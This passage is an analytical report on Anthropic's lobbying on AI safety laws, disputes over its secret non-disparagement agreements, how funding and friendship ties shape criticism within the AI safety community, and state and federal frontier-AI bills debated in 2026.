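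Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticised in earlier posts, which Ngo thought were careless. The shares gave him no obvious reason to defend Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. They might have made him less receptive to sweeping attacks on AI companies, but his argument about vague standards doesn't depend on his finances.

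Samin replied that a simple conclusion can be true, and that a system with many parts can still deserve to be called untrustworthy as a whole. He said he had deliberately gone beyond the bare facts because an employee who already has an explanation for each incident might never ask how likely they all are together. He offered to edit anything wrong or unfair, and made several corrections.

Some of the exchange was about Samin himself. Ngo had wondered whether a Russian background might make him quicker to assume bad faith from people in power. Samin objected to being attacked over his origins and wanted to discuss the facts. Another commenter agreed that speculating about anyone's psychology was unfriendly and of little use. Very few comments went through the lobbying claims one at a time.

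Others questioned whether it makes sense to trust or distrust a company at all. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic consists of executives, staff, directors and investors who influence different decisions. He still thought many employees took their leaders' word too readily. He didn't expect them to do much about it, since most were busy with their own jobs and would need a lot of time to judge whether the company was behaving badly on, say, a state bill.

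Another commenter thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were plotting to deceive their staff, partly because the company is full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter thought it more likely that the leaders meant well but had biased beliefs, described their own actions too favourably, or failed to supervise staff who cared less about the mission. Although Samin's title would suggest a much harsher view to most people, he said this was closer to his view than another reader's suggestion that the leaders might be using their persuasiveness to mislead employees.

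### The response from Anthropic staff

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who states that his views are his own, wrote that he was very tired of these threads but would answer this one. He said he had a lot of non-public information that pointed in a very different direction from Samin's. He said that several of the claims came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic before, and that many more were hostile interpretations of events. In some cases he accepted the facts but strongly disagreed with the framing. He did not specify which claims each of these objections applied to.

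He still thought working at Anthropic, even outside safety roles, was a great way to contribute to AI safety. He had already done what Samin was asking of employees, and had a written list of things that would make him quit in protest.

Samin invited him to correct any errors, in private if necessary, and said that several people had shown him misleading personal messages from Clark. He did not publish the messages, so he and Hatfield-Dodds were each asking readers to trust separate evidence that readers could not see. One commenter complained that Hatfield-Dodds's comments amounted to little more than asking people to defer to his judgement. The complaint is correct, and it also applies to Samin's unsourced claims.

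A more specific exchange concerned SB 1047. Samin had written that Anthropic lobbied hard to weaken the bill, tried to kill it, and behaved better than its rivals only because of internal pressure. A defender of the company rated these claims "complicated, false, and false". The defender said the first was complicated because Anthropic had been trying to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could, but gave no evidence against the other two.

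An unconvinced critic asked whether Anthropic could have said that the strong bill was better, even if it was doomed. The critic also offered the defender a sentence to sign, stating that Anthropic's leaders had always done their best to increase regulation that would slow down AI progress. The defender replied that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context. That may be so, but Anthropic's July letter shows that the company did not think the strong bill was better.

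### Evidence that could settle a claim about private lobbying

To prove that Anthropic said one thing in public and another in private, a critic has to show that a meeting took place, what the company asked for there, and what it was saying in public at the time. The public statements are easy to find, and public records can often help show that a meeting took place. Senior European Commission officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists, and companies that lobby Congress file quarterly reports on the bills and issues they raised. But the American reports do not give the company's position, so a filing that listed "preemption of state AI laws" would not show whether Anthropic was for or against it.

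The best evidence of what a company asked for is a document from the time, such as an email, a briefing paper, an official's notes, or a draft bill. For the claim about Clark, a follow-up email to Obernolte's office might be enough if it showed what Clark wanted Congress to pass in exchange for overriding state laws. For the EU code, the message to the board would show who was worried and why, and Anthropic's comments on the drafts would show whether it tried to weaken the text. Two briefing papers with the same arguments, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, would support Samin's claim about shared talking points in the meetings on mandatory RSPs.

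A named witness to the meeting would be the next best evidence, especially if someone from another organisation remembered it the same way. Even an anonymous witness could help by giving the meeting's date and the exact request. Anthropic could then confirm or deny the account, and a false denial would be risky because somebody else might have kept notes.

Anthropic can best settle these claims because it has its own emails and briefing papers. It could publish what it sent to Obernolte and to European officials, with names removed if necessary. A general statement that it supports sensible regulation would not show whether the claims are true.

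## How funders, jobs and friendships affected open criticism

Samin withheld the names of most of his sources, and the people in Washington and the EU who told similar stories in 2024 would not go on the record either. One possible reason is that the AI safety community is small and has unusually close ties to Anthropic. Several of the community's biggest donors were early investors in the company, a co-founder of its largest grant-maker is married to Anthropic's president, and many of its members have friends at Anthropic or would like to work there. Critics say these ties keep people quiet, while Anthropic's political opponents complain that safety groups speak on the company's behalf.

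### Investors, grant-makers and family

Three early investors in Anthropic also gave money to AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million funding round that Anthropic announced in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in it. Tallinn invested again in the next round, which Anthropic says Sam Bankman-Fried led. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud. According to Fortune (2025), FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic eventually sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

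Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he accepts that people can fairly criticise it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause new research for six months. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reported that year that he thought he had failed. One forum writer warned him that investing in a company can make it socially harder to speak out about it later.

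Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A spokesperson said that the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will presumably still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

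Coefficient's AI policy staff say they spend almost no time advocating specific policies themselves. Instead, they fund many organisations that do, some of which have opposing aims. Coefficient also funds technical work. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI later asked to analyse a breach by AI agents.

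Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He once shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then advising Open Philanthropy. Anthropic had hired Karnofsky by February 2025, and he led the rewrite of its RSP released a year later. Before joining, he had moved to a job with no authority over grants. At the time, he told readers that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he advocated would mostly reduce the value of his family's shares, if they affected it at all. He added that he didn't expect everyone to find this reassuring.

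Anthropic also recruits from the community. Nearly 30 of its employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that was more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

The largest donations are still to come. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to about $11 billion annually, compared with the roughly $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give across all its causes in 2026. But Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing describes the pledges as not legally binding, and the founders may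 have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. About half of the company's 5,300 employees also take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one they pledge. Many of them cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Few groups have received any of this money, but those that haven't may already be thinking about it. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might one day review the company's safety claims.

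### The concealed non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it. According to a description that Willison (2024) reproduced, the promise lasted for life and staff could not admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

Around the start of July, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, based on private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened to take back shares, as OpenAI had.

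A current employee and a former one replied that they had signed no such agreement. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's staff did not see their agreement until they left, and Anthropic might have offered its version only to some departing employees.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then responded for the company in comments collected on the page *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He said Anthropic had never tied such agreements to shares that staff had already earned, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission, he said, and had been removing the terms since June 1. People who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising concerns about safety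 at the company. Jack Clark confirmed that this was Anthropic's official position.

McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the ones he knew of clearly forbade it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, then confirmed that he had signed one. He said its terms explicitly banned him from discussing its existence, and that he could not see how he might have misread them. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about his agreement.

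In a second reply, McCandlish said the company was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Habryka complained that this still did not answer his question and asked for a plain statement that Anthropic had done so. His complaint was fair, although Nanda's confirmation had left little doubt about the answer.

The best defence of Anthropic is that these terms are ordinary. One startup founder found both the ban on criticism and the confidentiality clause in two standard severance letters, one from a leading law firm and one from an investor. An employee who refused to sign such a letter would usually lose a few weeks' or months' pay, a much smaller threat than losing millions of dollars in shares. Anthropic had also started removing the terms before Habryka wrote about them, though only after the OpenAI story broke, and it told the public only after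 he wrote.

Even an ordinary clause is unusually damaging when a company tells outsiders that its own staff will hold it to account. If former employees may be bound by a secret agreement, outsiders can't tell whether their silence means they are satisfied. This applies even to those who never signed one, since outsiders don't know who did.

It was also unclear how much the company had conceded. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. Anthropic released him from his own agreement completely, but he noted that its position on other people's agreements remained uncertain. Later that month, Anthropic sent its letter on SB 1047. A former employee who thought the company was weakening a safety law might reasonably have wondered whether saying so counted as raising a concern about safety at Anthropic.

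### Why people might hold back without signing anything

Most members of the AI safety community have never worked for Anthropic, so they could not have signed its agreements. If they hold back criticism, it may be because they fear losing a grant, want a job or access to the company's models, have friends there, or agree with it.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy would never tell a group to avoid annoying Moskovitz or the funder's potential allies, but that a group that failed to take the hint would get less and less money. The commenter said the funder was fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI because that relationship was already ruined. In TimothyTelleenLawton's *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka argues that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation limits which grants Open Philanthropy makes. Open Philanthropy disputed this in writing. Another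 forum writer had heard a few people complain that the funder made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies out of fear of the effect on Anthropic. A reader asked for specific examples.

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team gave a very different account. He wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies, but that this still happened "too infrequently". A colleague compiled a list of examples of such criticism, although Open Philanthropy later admitted that it had never funded the publication two of the listed writers worked for. The original post was a strong public statement for a funder, but it criticised AI companies as a group without naming Anthropic. It also accepted that some organisations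 might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies.

The testimony about access is more direct. Researchers who study large models often need the companies' help, sometimes before a model's release. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus writes that many people in AI safety consciously criticise frontier labs less in order to stay on good terms with them, and that "many of them have told me so". These people are anonymous, but their reports are more believable than most rumours because they were admitting something unflattering about themselves. Brangus gives no example of a lab cutting somebody off for criticism, so people may be afraid of something that rarely happens.

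Even moderate self-censorship can mislead outsiders. Suppose 100 people in the community follow Anthropic's lobbying closely, and half support it while half disapprove. If half of the critics keep quiet, but only a tenth of the supporters do, outsiders will hear from 25 critics and 45 supporters. They will think supporters outnumber critics by almost two to one, when the two groups are the same size.

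The effect of friendship is harder to study, because few people will say publicly that they went easy on a company for a friend's sake. Brangus writes that Anthropic's employees, who have shares worth millions and many close friends at work, would find it very hard to conclude that they and those friends were making the world worse. Their friends outside the company presumably feel a weaker version of this pressure. It does not stop everyone, since Brangus is friends with some Anthropic employees and still wrote an essay telling readers not to trust the company.

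Finally, people may not be holding back at all. Many sincerely prefer Anthropic to its rivals. One employee, answering a long attack on the company, wrote that he would have quit and spoken out years ago if he agreed with it. But some of the apparent agreement is misread silence. Brangus has respected friends who complain that people assume they are huge fans of anyone they don't publicly criticise.

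In a particular case, it may be possible to tell these explanations apart by watching what happens when the circumstances change.

| Reason for holding back | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing grants | The group becomes blunter after it finds another funder |
| Hope of a job or access | The group goes easy on every lab whose help it wants, whoever funds it |
| Friendship | People criticise the company's policies more readily than its staff, and say more in private |
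| Sincere agreement | People say the same in private, and go on saying it after their ties to the company end |

These tests are imperfect because the reasons can influence one another. Someone who takes a job at Anthropic and makes friends there may sincerely come to agree with the company. Brangus says that selling out often "feels exactly like not selling out".

A funder can also affect what the public hears without scaring anyone into silence. If it believes working with AI companies does more good than attacking them, it will tend to fund groups that believe the same. Those groups may all say exactly what they think, but there will be fewer attacks on AI companies than if the money had gone elsewhere. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient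 could have turned her down simply because it thought her strategy was bad, but PauseAI US would be short of money either way.

### Who criticised Anthropic openly

People with ties to Anthropic's funders have criticised it openly, so the strongest version of the complaint, that people who depend on this money don't dare to, is false. Max Tegmark is president of the institute that Tallinn co-founded, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. Tegmark still attacked the company by name in the middle of the lobbying fight over SB 1047, comparing its proposals for the bill to banning clinical trials.

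Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, is another counterexample. It published a detailed account of the money and friendships linking Anthropic to the community. The article included Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and quoted a warning that people could portray groups that take money from AI company staff as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

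Groups that held back are much harder to identify. An organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities may have no reason to comment on a state bill, so you can't learn much from its silence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs at Anthropic after the SB 1047 fight, which annoyed some critics. It may have been protecting a relationship, or it may have thought the jobs were good. If Brangus is right, the people most likely to be holding back are researchers who need early access to models, and their employers might not know.

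Criticism became more open over time. In July 2024, most of the detailed objections to Anthropic's letter came from individual forum writers. By October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode was arguing publicly with Amodei, and critics had organised campaigns such as the MisAnthropic Statement. Over the same period, the money a critic might forgo grew enormously. If money were the main thing keeping people quiet, criticism should have become rarer. It might have grown even faster without the money, but other things clearly mattered more, probably including Anthropic's conduct and the growing power of its models.

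The pressure could still increase when employees start giving away their shares. TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on what the AI companies were worth. If a watchdog published a damaging report on Anthropic and the share price halved, donors who give in Anthropic shares would have half as much to give to that watchdog and every other group they support. The watchdog's staff would understand this even if nobody threatened them.

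On the other hand, a few thousand employees with different opinions may be harder to offend all at once than a single dominant funder. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Anthropic's donors were "just [a] bunch of individuals" and that he had basically no idea what they would do. If the donors make their own decisions, a group that upsets Coefficient will have other people to ask for money, but if most of them follow Coefficient's advice, the community will depend on Coefficient even more than before.

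Some groups already have rules to protect their independence. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major decisions about risk. Transformer's publisher also refuses personal donations from employees of frontier companies. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI labs. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from the labs' employees. Banning only corporate money would not be enough to protect groups' independence, because most donations are expected to come from individuals.

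### What the critics had to gain

The critics have interests too. Nanda worked for one of Anthropic's main competitors when he confirmed the secret agreement. Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone, relies on donations and so competes for money with other groups in the community. Elmore accused a funder that had not funded her. Richard Ngo, who criticized Samin's post, held shares in OpenAI.

How much a critic's personal stake matters depends on the claim. Nanda described a contract he had signed, and Anthropic released him from it, so his job at a rival makes no difference. Elmore made a claim about other people's motives, which she could not observe. A rejected applicant may well know more than an outsider about how a funder behaves, but is also more likely to assume the worst. Her accusation would be much stronger with an email, or with testimony from someone who took part in the decision.

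Some critics of Anthropic risk less personally than people may assume. An organisation that wants to stop AI development has little chance of getting Anthropic's money, and attacking the company may help it attract donors who share its views. The critics with the most to lose are probably those who agree with Anthropic on many things and might work for it, take its employees' money or test its models. Their criticism should therefore count for more, but they also have the most reason to keep it private.

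### The charge that safety groups work for Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would benefit it at the expense of smaller companies. On this view, groups that warn about AI and lobby for safety laws are helping Anthropic, whether they mean to or not. Coefficient gets a milder version of this complaint. When Smith told Berger that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not".

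OpenAI suspected a different rival, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that around the same time, OpenAI defended sending subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits, including Encode. Musk had sued OpenAI, Encode had filed a brief supporting his case, and OpenAI found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its restructuring. A group can take help from one company and share aims with another, but the same few nonprofits cannot have been secretly working for every company that disliked OpenAI.

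How a group acts when Anthropic wants something different is a good test of whether it is a front. Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic asked legislators to cut heavily. A front would have written the bill Anthropic wanted. Encode's later argument with Amodei is also hard to explain if Encode works for him.

Some people in the community hold a version of this suspicion that would be almost impossible to disprove. One LessWrong commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever done anything about AI safety that pointed to a plan other than helping Anthropic win the race. When somebody listed grants to Redwood Research, several university researchers and dozens of others, the commenter replied that a grant counted only if it reduced the danger from AI and could not plausibly be part of a plan to help Anthropic get there first. Hardly any grant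 could pass that test, because almost any useful safety research might help Anthropic too.

The charge is closest to the truth for Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safety laws. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to Canelakes, and announced the donations. Anyone who hears from the group should know who funds it. But the group supported Alex Bores, so Anthropic's money helped a politician who had wanted a stronger law than the company did.

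## January to September 2026: Anthropic's support for audits and stricter state laws

Anthropic gave its first $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. This was a fifth of Leading the Future's funding, but it supported candidates who wanted AI laws. The donation did not commit Anthropic to any particular law, since a candidate who favours regulation may want nothing stricter than a transparency rule. Over the following months Anthropic became much more specific. It backed compulsory audits in Illinois and outside testing of models in Massachusetts, and in June it published a federal proposal that included government power to block a model's release.

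### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published the proposal alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei's main reason for asking for more was one of the company's own models, Claude Mythos Preview. The model, announced in April, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He thought this proved that AI models now mattered to national security, and he expected biological dangers to follow, then dangers from AI systems acting on their own.

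The proposal, called the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's computing threshold is ten times higher, and its main duties depend on revenue, not spending. The spending test would cover a lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, once its spending passed $1 billion a year.

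Developers would do most of the testing themselves. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and, every six months, a report on their overall level of risk. Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models, question the company, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk.

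A company that picks its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledged this and suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common fund. But these were ideas for lawmakers to consider, and a law could follow most of the framework without including them.

Anthropic was also vague about who could block a model. It offered "a range of options", built around a government agency that would review the published reports. The agency could act if:

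- a report or evaluation was missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator had found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

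One of the safeguards Anthropic suggested would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the agency's scientists thought a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed, the agency could do nothing. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei named as his model for AI regulation, can ground an aircraft on its own judgement.

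Still, the framework differs greatly from the letter Anthropic sent to California in July 2024. Anthropic now wanted an agency that could seek a fine as soon as a developer skipped a required test, before anyone was hurt. The fines would increase with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also reversed its position on whistleblowers, asking for protection for employees and contractors and an anonymous way for them to report serious dangers to the public.

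Anthropic did not change its position on incident reports. The framework has the same 15-day deadline that the company requested in 2024, with no shorter deadline for emergencies. That is weaker than what California and New York already required, and weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the Illinois bill.

### The new terms for preemption

In 2025 Amodei wanted state laws to stay narrow and give way to a national transparency standard. A year later, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to displace only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. It also wanted courts to settle doubtful cases in the states' favour, and said that obeying the federal law should not give a company immunity from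 state lawsuits. This put Anthropic at odds with President Trump, who had urged Congress to supersede state rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

This strict-sounding condition is hard to apply because much of the framework is a list of options. If the "strongest measures" include a government ban on releasing dangerous models, few bills would qualify. But Anthropic also wrote that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit it later. A company that wanted to support a weak bill with broad preemption could cite that passage, and its critics could cite the "strongest measures." The question became a practical one in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had based on the framework leaked.

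### Illinois

Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by the time Anthropic published the framework, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law has the same core as SB 53, and its main addition is an annual independent audit starting in January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it and quarterly summaries to company directors.

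The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. If a company promises a demanding test of whether its model can help with biological weapons and then skips it, the auditor should notice, but a company that promises a weak test and runs it will still pass.

In *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, CNHI quotes an objection in committee that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who could do the job. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, says he thinks the audit provisions are well designed. He still expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least difficulty, because the companies will choose and pay them and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed standards.

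Requests from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans shaped the amendments, which delayed the law's deadline from 2027 to 2028. CNHI does not attribute the delay to any one party, so the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic softened the bill.

Anthropic probably gave up little by endorsing the bill. OpenAI endorsed it too, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took the two endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous, though it called the bill "meaningfully stronger" than earlier laws. The trade groups that kept opposing the bill, including one backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had to do so without the two companies.

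Anthropic had less company in opposing another Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability and which OpenAI backed. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, citing Wired, reports that Anthropic lobbied privately to change or kill the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The shield would presumably have protected Anthropic as well. The company had told California in 2024 that developers should pay for catastrophes they carelessly helped to cause, and in Illinois it defended that principle against a rival. This reported lobbying for stricter treatment of AI companies is the opposite of what Samin's unnamed sources described.

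### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois. On July 23 it passed AI safety rules as part of a large economic development package that also dealt with housing, cryptocurrency kiosks and electric scooters (Will Brownsberger, *Economic Development Bill*, 2026). Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) described the AI rules as the most stringent any state had attempted.

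Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, writes that independent evaluators would have to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Illinois auditors check whether a company kept its promises, whereas Massachusetts evaluators would test what the model can do, so a company could not pass merely by running the weak test it had promised.

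Anthropic supported the Massachusetts rules, and Fernandez wrote that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project also supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and asked legislators to consider, as a compromise, something like the Illinois audit, which had recently been the strictest rule in the country.

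The rules may never take effect. Mendelsohn explains that the state's House passed its own version of the package with no frontier AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers began trying to reconcile the versions on July 30 and had not agreed by December 3. The bill will die if they do not finish by January 5, 2027.

### The Great American AI Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was a compromise in which Obernolte accepted federal safety rules and Trahan accepted preemption of state laws. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which offered almost nothing in return.

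The safety rules borrowed heavily from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the biggest additions to SB 53's requirements were about evaluators. The federal government would license them, and large developers would have to hire one every six months to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

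Safety advocates disagreed about the draft. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thought it was good for safety, mainly because the federal government needs years to build the expertise to regulate AI. He argued that Congress could not create a competent regulator in a few weeks if AI became a serious threat to national security.

Bullock agreed with that argument and added others. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these documents and for the evaluators. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

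His main reason was preemption. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure what it covered, but judges tend to look at what a state law does in practice. For example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law on child safety in chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

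Bullock worried even more that the draft would block future state laws. States had been much quicker than Congress to regulate AI, and he expected them to pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. He also found a gap in the enforcement provisions, which would let the government punish a developer for failing to hire an evaluator but perhaps not for ignoring everything the evaluator recommended.

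Whether the draft was worth passing depends on how much good those future state laws would do and how soon federal expertise would be needed. But Bullock's position has an advantage over a simple yes or no, because Congress could build a competent federal regulator without canceling chatbot laws. He could ask for the regulator and still object to canceling the laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors seem to have listened. On July 23 they and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworks the draft's main safety provisions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes much narrower preemption, limited to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The table compares the two bills with Anthropic's framework.

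| | Anthropic's framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Much the same as SB 53 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Evaluator reviews the developer's risk reports | Licensed evaluator every six months | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed evaluator for the very largest developers |
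| Power to stop a model | Several options, mostly triggered by missing reports or a finding of significant risk | Court orders against violations | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fines | Rise with worldwide revenue | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws | No preemption without an equally strong federal law | Three-year block on laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Block on state rules covering the same safety functions |

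The very largest developers are those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Their evaluators would need full access to company records. An evaluator that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then restrict the model's release, its further development or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with the option of renewal. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

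Anthropic had reason to want such a procedure. On June 12 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the legal basis was questionable and pointed out that the company got no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order.

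The bill also discourages lenient evaluations. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An evaluator that approved a dangerous model would risk its whole business, which is a better incentive than anything in the Illinois law.

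The standard that evaluators would apply is more worrying, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple calculation, a model expected to bring $1 trillion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $500 billion. Officials could also raise the computing and size thresholds but not lower them, although Anthropic's own framework warned that dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

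Even so, most of the earlier opposition among safety advocates softened. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode described it as meaningfully better than the draft but said important issues remained. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The timing matters because large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The bill would also override the audit requirements in Illinois and, if they pass, the evaluation requirements in Massachusetts.

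Anthropic's public position on the two bills is less clear. In a summary of the framework, Anthropic asked for blocking power beyond "existing proposals in Congress", which by then included the Great American AI Act draft. The draft's preemption was also much broader than Anthropic said it would accept, so by the company's own test Congress should not have passed it.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer because its emergency powers reach models that a company uses only internally, while the remedies in Anthropic's framework mostly concern release. But its fines do not grow with a company's revenue, and a lab with no revenue would escape its audits. Trahan's office quoted no AI developers among the bill's supporters, so Anthropic's absence is weak evidence of its position. In October, critics compared the bill with Anthropic's own leaked draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety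 first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker.

### Whether Anthropic led or followed

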